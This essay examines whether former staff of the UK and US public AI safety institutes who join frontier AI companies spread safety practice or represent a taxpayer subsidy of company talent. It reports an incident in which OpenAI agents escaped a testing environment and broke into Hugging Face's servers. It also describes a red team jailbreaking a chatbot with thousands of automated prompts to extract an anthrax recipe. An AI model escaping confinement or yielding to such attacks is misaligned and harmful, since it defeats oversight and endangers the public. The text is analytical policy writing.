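# Former Staff of Public AI Safety Institutes in Frontier AI Companies: Spreading Safety Practice or Subsidising Talent

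## Public AI safety institutes and the people who work in them

Public AI safety institutes are government-funded bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Both compete for researchers with frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some institute staff later move to these companies, and people who follow AI policy disagree about the effects. Some think former staff bring testing skills and cautious habits to the people who build AI and decide when to release it. Others think taxpayers are paying to train staff who end up making AI more powerful. Another concern is that the institutes lose experts and may go easy on companies that could later employ their staff. The overall effect depends largely on what these people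 and companies would have done if no public institute had existed.

### Origins, mandate and changing names

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Since 14 February 2025 it has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI for short). It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department had one AI researcher when the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the new body, as he recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year the institute had more than 30.

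In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued for the institute largely on the grounds that companies ran most tests of the most advanced systems themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The department gave the institute three jobs: to run evaluations, to do research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it will do once someone has got round its safeguards. The department also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

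The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The latest name is in line with President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) covers in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. A House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the body into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (also CAISI), so the name may change again.

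Japan set up a similar institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues group the three together as technical government bodies that have a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it regulates the market too.

### Testing by agreement

Because the institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model, they depend on agreements. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) has the fullest account of how the British agreement came about. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that they would let the government see new models before release, but nobody had settled the details. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and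 the government dropped the request once it was clear that testers could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface.

The companies could still watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, they agreed not to log the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers use stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

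By January 2025, UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. CAISI's predecessor signed its own access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). UK AISI also tests open models, which anyone can download, and found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

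This access depends on the companies' goodwill. British officials concluded early that friendly relations with the companies mattered more than winning an argument over model weights, and Irving conceded that such relationships are hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". It is less clear how much the institute sees in return. UK AISI advertises privileged access to the companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. If the newspaper is right, a researcher who leaves for a company takes mostly knowledge of how to test models, and little about how the company's rivals make theirs.

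### Size, money and where the staff come from

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total, so the number of researchers may be somewhat lower. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) but did not say over how many years, so the new annual budget is uncertain.

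CAISI is far smaller than UK AISI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and ABC News puts that at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in October 2024. A bill before Congress would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew that amendment and another that would have lifted a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. If five researchers left for industry, UK AISI would lose around a twentieth of its technical staff, while an institute of a dozen people would lose close to half.

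Many of the senior people came from AI companies. Jade Leung, who joined the British institute in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving and the research director Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The phrase "revolving door" usually refers to officials who leave for the companies they oversee or test, but here people move in both directions, presumably taking their working habits with them. This also makes it harder to say who trained whom. If a researcher trained at OpenAI, spent two years in government and then went back to a company, the public would have subsidised only what those two years added.

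### What a researcher learns there

Much of the job is finding out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester phrased the request badly, allowed too few attempts or gave it no tools. The department's founding paper already listed underestimating models' abilities as a research problem. To avoid this, testers rework their instructions and build software that lets the model run commands, look at the results and try again. The field calls this elicitation. UK AISI was good at it early on. In May 2024, Hogarth reported that the institute's agents, models equipped in this way to carry out a series of actions, placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

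Testers also use threat modelling to decide which abilities are worth measuring. They work out, step by step, how someone could cause serious harm and where an AI system would make a difference. One of UK AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

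The institutes also test safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, using "red teams" that play the attacker. The New York Times watched four members of the British institute's red team ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back.

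Writing a safety case draws on all these skills. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. To support the claim that a model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon, for example, the writer has to show that the tests covered the steps where a novice would get stuck, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the safeguards hold against a determined attacker. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a reviewer looks for the weakest. The British institute has researched safety cases but does not use them to certify models. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was not yet strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some of the necessary experiments could take place only inside the companies. Researchers who want to run those experiments therefore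 have a reason other than money to move to a company.

### Pay, contracts and turnover

Money is a reason too. The UK's AI Security Institute pays technical staff a civil-service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", and makes a pension contribution worth 28.97% of the base salary but not of the allowance. Below the senior leadership, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's £145,000 maximum, although such packages may cover several years.

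The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes a similar gap in the United States. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that applies to the vast majority of federal workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The federation argued for a new laboratory outside the federal pay rules, so it had an interest in making the gap look wide, but the British reports also describe a gap. The figures cover total compensation, which at AI companies often includes shares, so comparing salaries alone would leave out much of the difference. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, according to The New York Times, was close to a $900 billion valuation by May 2026.

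UK AISI takes people on as full-time employees, on secondment (a temporary loan from another employer) and on consulting contracts. Its careers page lists no standard contract length. Some staff speak of a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expected to leave from the start. The institute recruits technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsors their visas, so it draws on the same international pool as the companies. It largely provides what economists call general training, which raises a worker's value to many employers and not only to the one that provides it. An employer that offers such training and has a legal or political ceiling on pay should expect staff to leave.

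It can instead offer access to unreleased models, influence on policy and the freedom to publish. CAISI has recently had less of that freedom to offer. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that staff had left. It had also lost one director within days of hiring in April and the next after a few months, and still had no permanent head. The institute in London has also changed leaders, with less disorder. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute now lists Irving as a former chief scientist. An interim director ran it in May. By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham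 from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Safety culture, safety work and capability work

When somebody changes employer, their skills are easier to trace than their influence on culture. The more ambitious claim about former staff is that they also affect a company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how it treats risk when safety competes with speed or cost. Such a culture would show in choices like Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A single decision is weak evidence of such a culture, since a company might do the same to protect its reputation.

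The complaint about public subsidy depends on a different distinction, between safety work and capability work. Safety work, such as the red team's attack on the anthrax safeguards, is meant to reduce the risks of AI systems, while capability work, such as training a model to write better software, is meant to make them more powerful. Plenty of work does both. Testers use the techniques that put UK AISI's agents near the top of the GAIA ranking to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but a company could use the same techniques to build a more useful product. Even the red team's findings have commercial value. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said of the companies that "they actually strengthen their system with us", and a model that is harder to misuse is easier to sell to a bank or a hospital. The part of safety work that also makes AI more powerful or more marketable is usually called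 capability spillover.

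## The case that former staff bring safety practice into companies

A public institute can advise a frontier company about a release but can't make the decision. People who welcome institute staff joining companies see it as a way to put experienced testers next to the managers who approve releases. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full for public AI safety institutes, but parts of it appear in proposals for international research centres and in safety researchers' explanations of why they changed jobs.

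Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, come close to making this case in general terms. They want Europe to build an AI research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They attribute CERN's success partly to scientists who come for a while and then return to their home institutions and companies, taking knowledge and contacts with them. On this view, departures are part of what a public laboratory is for. But Hoos and Irgens do not measure the benefit, and CERN does not test the products of the companies its scientists return to.

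In the strongest version of the argument for AI institutes, a researcher at a public institute tests models from several companies, learns how such tests go wrong, and gains nothing from a successful launch. If that researcher then joins a company where a small team evaluates each new model, they could change how the whole company tests its models. Colleagues would pick up the same habits, and some would take them to their next employer.

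### Safety research close to the models

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave a good reason for keeping safety researchers inside companies. They discussed an "AI Safety Project", an international laboratory on the scale of CERN, with its own engineers and computing power and access to companies' models, and warned that it could pull safety research away from frontier developers. This matters because researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people building it, and a company also needs safety experts of its own.

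They suggested that company researchers could hold a second post at the project or advise it. They also thought the problem might shrink if AI safety became an established practice, separate from research and development. They did not decide whether such a project would be the best use of scarce experts. Five of the eleven authors had ties to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew how the companies worked but also had a reason to value research done there.

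The same warning applies to a national institute that hires from companies, as UK AISI has done. Staff who later return would partly address it. The company would lose an expert for two or three years and get back someone who had tested its competitors' models and knew what governments worry about. Researchers who alternate between the two also have only one employer at a time, so none of them has to help evaluate a model while employed by its developer. But this works only if enough people return, they return to safety work, and the company still has a safety team for them to join.

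How much researchers benefit from working close to a company's models depends on what they study. Ho and colleagues noted that researchers can develop evaluations and red-teaming methods with ordinary remote access to a model. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires access to the model's weights. Evaluators can therefore do much of their research from outside a company, so the better reason for them to join one is to influence what it does with the results.

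### Skill that is hard to write down

Companies can acquire some of an evaluator's skill without hiring the evaluator. The AI Security Institute has published its testing toolkit, Inspect, and in June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its own evaluations. Other skill is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully write it down.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help. Its engineers give the model one attempt at each of 20 tasks, and it completes two. Company policy requires extra safeguards if a model completes ten, so this one appears ready to launch without them.

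An evaluator who ran similar tests at a public institute reads the logs. In eight of the 18 failures, the model found the weak point in the network but then lost track of the task because the testing software cut off long outputs. In several others, it stopped after a single mistyped command. The evaluator suspects that the test understated the model's ability, so they stop the software from cutting off outputs, give the model somewhere to keep notes and allow ten attempts at each task.

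Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A real attacker could also try ten times. With these changes the model completes 11 tasks, and the company must add the safeguards under its own policy.

A manual could list all these repairs, but the evaluator also suspected that the score was wrong and had a sense of which repairs were worth trying in the few days available. Evaluators also need to know when to stop. If the model still makes no progress after several repairs, or if the testers' hints have started to solve the task for it, the low score is probably accurate. People learn this judgement largely by reading logs alongside someone who already has it, so a company may learn more from hiring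 that person than from a manual. The part of the skill that is hard to write down probably shrinks as institutes publish more of their tools and evaluators leave more of the log-reading to AI systems.

For this skill to change a decision, the company has to hire the evaluator, assign them to dangerous-capability testing and give them time to repeat a suspicious test. The new score then has to reach whoever approves the launch, and that person has to act on it. The repeat test is the step most likely to be skipped, because managers with a launch date and a reassuring score have little reason to run another, and outsiders would probably never learn that the first test was weak. A new score is harder to ignore once it has crossed a written threshold.

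### What counts as enough evidence

In the example, the engineers treated a low score as evidence of safety. Someone used to writing safety cases would do so only if the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving described spending most of the working week at UK AISI on safety cases for loss of control. These covered both models too weak to do severe harm and models strong enough to raise concerns about misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend.

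Tomek Korbak took this kind of experience to OpenAI. According to *Tomek Korbak*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he worked at UK AISI on safety cases and on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. At OpenAI he then worked on monitoring AI agents for misalignment. The work is similar enough that he very likely used at OpenAI what he had learned at UK AISI. However, he had also worked on honesty training at Anthropic, so not all of his safety experience came from UK AISI.

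A standard of evidence can have a wider effect than a skill, because it can shape launches in which the former institute researcher plays no part. The researcher might ask for missing evidence at a launch review, colleagues might come to expect the question, and someone might write the requirement into the company's procedures. Later launches could then be delayed until the evidence exists.

Safety practice is most likely to fail to spread from the recruit to their colleagues, since one newcomer in a large company usually adapts to the company. Irving thought that most people at AI companies mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. Former UK AISI staff have also never had to enforce the standard they bring, because the institute does not certify models.

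### Whom to ask

Former staff also bring useful contacts. If an engineer sees an AI agent behave strangely, a colleague who used to work at a public institute may know whom to ask about similar cases elsewhere. Companies can also raise such questions officially. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its existing work with Anthropic and OpenAI on weaknesses in their safeguards. A personal contact is useful earlier, when the employee has only a suspicion.

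The contact can affect a decision only if the employee is allowed to describe the problem, the outsider gives a useful answer, and the company acts on it. The first condition is the most likely to fail, because the details an outsider most needs are often confidential.

Korbak's time at OpenAI ended in a dispute over this. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and later fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI attributed his firing to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had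 broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The day before that statement, the three researchers published an open letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that safety staff "rely on close collaboration with outside experts" and that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak did his job well or shared too much. METR is not a public institute, and neither side has mentioned contacts from his time at UK AISI. Still, the researchers described former colleagues as afraid to speak, and an OpenAI employee with friends at a public institute now has reason to be more careful about calling them.

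### Standing to object

A person's reputation or post can make them hard to overrule, and Paul Christiano has both advantages. In September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is not strictly a former member of staff, since he is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI. In its announcement, the foundation emphasised his government experience and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano had also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he would have had considerable standing there even if he had never worked for the government.

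Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee has the formal power to require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly, for instance by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers.

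Christiano can change a decision only if he learns of a problem in time, he persuades the rest of the committee, which had four members in late 2025, and the company complies. An objection is most likely to fail when accepting it would cost the company a great deal of money. Formal powers help in such cases, and an ordinary safety researcher has none. But readers who replied to Christiano's statement doubted the powers would be enough. One argued that most of the danger arises while a company trains a model and uses it internally, before any decision about release. Another wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter, to act with less integrity.

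Christiano's two posts resemble the dual appointments that Ho and colleagues suggested. But he has promised to recuse himself at CAISI from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the centre loses his advice on much of its main work. If he left CAISI, he would no longer need to recuse himself, but he would also no longer speak as a current government adviser.

### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

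Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in November 2025, has given the most careful public account of why a safety-minded researcher might join a frontier company. He had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving. Because he did not come from a public institute, his reasons support moving into a company but offer little evidence about the value of public training.

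In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he wanted to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should think and behave. He thought that even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were bad. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see it up close and work with the people most likely to put safety methods into practice. He argued that frontier companies are unusually well placed for useful work such as studying dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models and giving governments credible evidence of it.

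Carlsmith conceded that most of the risk from misalignment may come from models that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions would help less. He also conceded that Anthropic might do more harm than good by intensifying the race between companies. He thought it probably did more good than harm, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He added in a footnote that an employee tends by default to strengthen whatever the employer is already doing. He still thought a person could do good inside a harmful company, depending on the job.

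Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on restraining AI development, and that they can do this better from outside the companies. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important, but replied that a pause mainly buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do. Companies can also make restraint more likely by publishing evidence of danger.

He had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company. He accepted that he was adding to the problem and urged others to consider working for governments, nonprofits and other companies. This concern should weigh more on someone leaving a public institute, because the move takes expertise from one of the few government bodies that have any.

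Carlsmith arranged to need Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, but he expected informal pressure as well. He also worried that his colleagues' opinions, his salary and his shares in the company could bias his judgement. When a reader argued that people who assess risks should not own such shares, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to keep the decision under review.

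His last worry was that his move would make people trust Anthropic more than they should. He tried to prevent this by saying bluntly that the chance of technology like Anthropic's destroying humanity's future was in double digits, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The risk of misplaced trust is probably greater when the recruit comes from government, because the public may take the move as official approval.

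Even so, Carlsmith was wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business. The same problem limits former institute staff. They may well improve a test or win a short delay, but the case that they bring safety practice into a company is weakest where the company has most to lose.

Irving faced a similar choice in 2024 and went the other way, from industry into UK AISI. Irving wrote that safety teams everywhere were short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to government policy, especially among senior researchers. All but one of the people Irving consulted agreed that the institute was the better choice. The essay was also a recruitment notice, so it should be read with some caution. But Irving and Carlsmith both asked where one more person would make the most difference, and the answer can change as institutes and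 companies grow. By that test, a researcher who leaves a public institute improves safety overall only if the company needs their skills more than the institute does.

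## The case that a public institute trains staff for companies at public expense

When a researcher leaves a public institute for a company, taxpayers have paid for the skills the company gains, even if the move improves safety. They have funded the researcher's salary, the time of the colleagues who taught them and the computing power they practised on, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars then hires the trained evaluator. On this view, the institute is a training school for some of the richest companies in the world, and it loses staff faster as its training improves.

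Some people who make this complaint think only that the companies should pay to train their own staff. Others think that safety researchers do harm once they join a frontier company, whoever trained them.

### Who pays for skills that other employers can use

The economist Gary Becker concluded in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) that firms in a competitive labour market offer general training only if they do not bear its cost. Suppose a firm teaches a worker to repair machines, a skill that many other firms could use. The firm must then match the wage those firms would pay or lose the worker, and in both cases it gets nothing back for the training.

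Trainees bear the cost of their training themselves, by accepting low pay while they learn. In Becker's notation, a trainee's wage is W = MP − C, where MP is the value of what the trainee could produce by working the whole time and C is the cost of the training, including the value of the work missed while learning. Trainees accept this because they keep the skill and can sell it to any employer.

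Becker's example of an employer that broke the rule was the American military. It paid for much of its pilots' and mechanics' training, then paid them less than civilian employers did. It easily found what Becker called "students" but lost many of its "graduates". Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces, and people with the most civilian skills were the least likely to re-enlist.

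UK AISI is in a similar position. An advertisement for a senior post, copied on the jobs site Jobijoba, splits the £145,000 maximum into a base salary of £68,770 and a talent allowance of £76,230. The allowance more than doubles the base salary, but the total is still far less than the companies pay. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute recruits well anyway. Becker's theory suggests that one reason is that recruits accept lower pay in return for training. That fits junior researchers better than senior ones like Irving, who had already led teams at AI companies. A senior researcher who turns down a multimillion-dollar package is working for the public at a large discount, and taxpayers may benefit overall even if that person leaves after two years.

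An auditor would judge whether the public has subsidised someone by comparing what it spent on them with the value of the work they did before leaving. A hypothetical junior researcher might earn £100,000 a year. In the first year, training costs another £40,000 and the researcher does testing worth £70,000 to the public, which leaves the public £70,000 down. In the second year, the researcher needs no training and does work worth £150,000, so the shortfall drops to £20,000. Taxpayers never recover that £20,000 if the researcher leaves then, but they end up £30,000 ahead if the researcher stays for a third year like the second.

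The value of the testing is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and preventing one serious cyberattack could be worth years of salaries. Short stays are still the most likely to leave taxpayers with a net loss. A military can hold recruits to an enlistment term that continues after their training, whereas UK AISI lists no standard contract length. A minimum term would protect the public's investment, but it would put off senior people with other offers.

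Some of the cost of turnover does not subsidise anyone. Becker pointed out that an employer's spending on finding and checking a recruit loses its value when the person leaves. For example, the job advertised on Jobijoba requires a security clearance, and a British clearance is of little use to a company in San Francisco.

### When the company gains

Publicly funded training may benefit the researcher rather than the company that hires them. In Becker's competitive market, the company pays a trained researcher exactly what the extra skill is worth, so the researcher gets the whole benefit and the public has subsidised a well-paid individual. The company profits only if the training raises the researcher's productivity by more than it raises their wage.

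Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) observed in *Beyond Becker* that many firms pay for general training, which is hard to explain with Becker's theory. German apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an outside exam, so other firms can use what they learn. A German survey in 1991 put the average cost of an apprentice at about DM 29,600 a year and the value of the apprentice's work at about DM 11,700. To make the net cost as low as possible, Acemoglu and Pischke left out part-time trainers and assumed that skilled workers produced twice what they earned. Firms with 500 or more employees still lost about DM 7,600 a year on each apprentice.

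Acemoglu and Pischke's *Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* explains why employers pay for general training by arguing that labour markets are less competitive than Becker assumed. Changing jobs takes time and effort, and other employers cannot easily tell how good a worker is, so an employer can pay people less than they produce. Training is worthwhile to the employer only if this gap between output and pay widens as the worker becomes more skilled. Otherwise, an untrained worker would be just as profitable. If training raises a worker's output by £50,000 a year and their wage by £30,000, the employer keeps £20,000 a year and has a reason to pay for the training. The firm chooses the amount of training τ at which c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ), where c′ is the cost of a little more training, f′ is the extra output and w′ is the extra wage. In the paper's terms, market frictions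 turn general skills into "de facto" specific ones, which are useful mainly to the current employer.

A later employer can profit from the same gap. If an evaluator's time at UK AISI makes them worth an extra £100,000 a year to OpenAI, and OpenAI raises its offer by £60,000, the company gains £40,000 a year without having paid for the training. This is the subsidy critics have in mind, and its size depends on how hard companies bid for the person. There are few frontier companies, which weakens a researcher's bargaining position, but they compete fiercely for the same people. UK AISI also publishes much of its research, so rival employers can judge how good its researchers are. The researcher probably keeps most of the gain.

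Secondment could produce a clearer subsidy. If the public paid the salary of someone on loan from a company, the company would get back a better-trained employee without having to compete with other employers for the new skills.

Economists would not necessarily object to a subsidy. Acemoglu and Pischke argued that firms provide too little general training because some of the benefit goes to future employers, and that public money can help correct this. But they warned that a subsidy can be a windfall for a firm if it does not change how much training the firm provides. If frontier companies would have trained as many evaluators themselves, UK AISI has mainly saved them money. They also warned that government training can lag behind what employers need, but this applies less to an institute whose staff practise on unreleased models.

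### Why a subsidy may do no harm

Airlines saved money by hiring pilots the military had trained, and their passengers were no less safe. Similarly, if a former UK AISI evaluator improves OpenAI's tests, taxpayers have paid for something OpenAI could have afforded, but the public is still better protected. Harm can also occur without a subsidy, if someone a company trained works briefly in government and then leaves to work on more powerful models.

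If companies had to pay the institute a large enough fee for each person they hired from it, that would satisfy people who object only to the subsidy. People who think that safety researchers do harm by joining them would still object.

### The argument against joining a frontier company

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do more harm than good on average. One reason is that techniques for inspecting models and making them behave as intended can also help a company turn them into products. Another is that researchers who study a dangerous ability may inspire colleagues to build it. Ellen also doubted that safety researchers could catch up with the engineers around them, who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

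The strength of the commercial objection depends on what former staff did at the institute. Companies already get UK AISI's red-team findings free, so a red-teamer who moves may add little. The objection is stronger for someone who was developing new methods, because the institute had no product to sell, whereas a company can use those methods in its own products first.

Ellen's next reason was reputational cover, or "safety-washing". A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a security specialist at a software company, reports that Bilal Chughtai had the same worry. Chughtai also doubted that safety researchers inside a company could do much to constrain it when revenue and power were at stake. When a company hires a former government tester, taxpayers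 have helped to build part of the reputation it gains.

Ellen also worried about pressure on individual researchers. Managers can move a safety researcher to product work, and the researcher must comply or risk being fired. Ellen had heard secondhand that this was happening at Google DeepMind but could not confirm it. Long hours among colleagues with the same pay and employer may also wear down a person's independent judgement. OpenAI's firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni makes the concern about pressure more credible. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), the three said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts. That could happen whichever side is right about why they were fired.

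Several readers disagreed with Ellen, including Benjamin from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose job board she had criticised for listing posts at these companies. He replied that working at such a company can be the best step for some people, even outside a safety team. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to take great care before joining an organisation that might do enormous harm.

Another commenter argued that refusing the job achieves little, because someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and the company will still advertise its safety work almost as effectively. The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive employee who takes the danger seriously can influence colleagues. The commenter also saw a case for taking capability jobs, because managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist who worries about catastrophe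 but may listen to an engineer who does.

Ellen replied that this reasoning covers only one person at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would hear that the companies had failed on safety. Ellen would rather have "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the posts. The commenter is probably right about a single researcher, because the public would never notice one refusal. Ellen's point is stronger for a public institute. If it celebrated staff who left for frontier companies, it would be endorsing those companies on the government's behalf.

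They also disagreed about whether insiders would ever warn the public. The commenter expected whistleblowers to come forward once the danger was real, and Ellen asked why none had done so already. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on social media that they had resigned from Anthropic over the risk that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Few people would have noticed the same warning from someone who had never worked at a frontier company. This favours having worried people inside the companies, although Coxon drew the attention by leaving.

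Institute staff who leave government can also work for organisations that use AI. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* argues that banks, hospitals and software firms need their own safety specialists, because many failures appear only once a model has access to real data and permissions. According to the essay, 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some capacity, but fewer than 12% say their strategy for governing AI is well defined and properly funded. An evaluator who joined a bank would still use publicly funded skills but would not lend credibility to a frontier company. The case against joining a frontier company is therefore stronger for evaluators than for interpretability researchers, since the essay concedes that interpretability researchers need access to the inside of models.

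### Taxpayers in one country, companies in another

Training people for private employers has always been part of a publicly funded university's job, and few taxpayers mind. But the scale of the movement into AI has begun to worry some academics. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving university posts for AI companies, and warns that expertise is becoming concentrated there. Governments set up safety institutes, by contrast, to keep some of that expertise in public hands.

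Britain has a further reason for concern because the companies most likely to hire its institute's staff are American-owned. These are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If the hypothetical researcher who left with £20,000 of training costs unrecovered took a much better-paid job in a company's London office, the extra income tax could cover that sum within a year, but if the job were in San Francisco, most of the tax would go to the United States.

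The institute also benefits from training that companies provide, since Leung and Irving had both worked at OpenAI before joining it. Britain may have gained more than it has lost from staff moving in both directions. People in Britain are also safer if a former UK AISI evaluator makes an American model harder to misuse. British taxpayers have most reason to feel cheated when someone whose training they funded moves abroad and does capability work.

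Britain cannot count on early access to models in return for training companies' staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. If the request had stood, a former employee could have been working in California on a model that the institute was not allowed to test.

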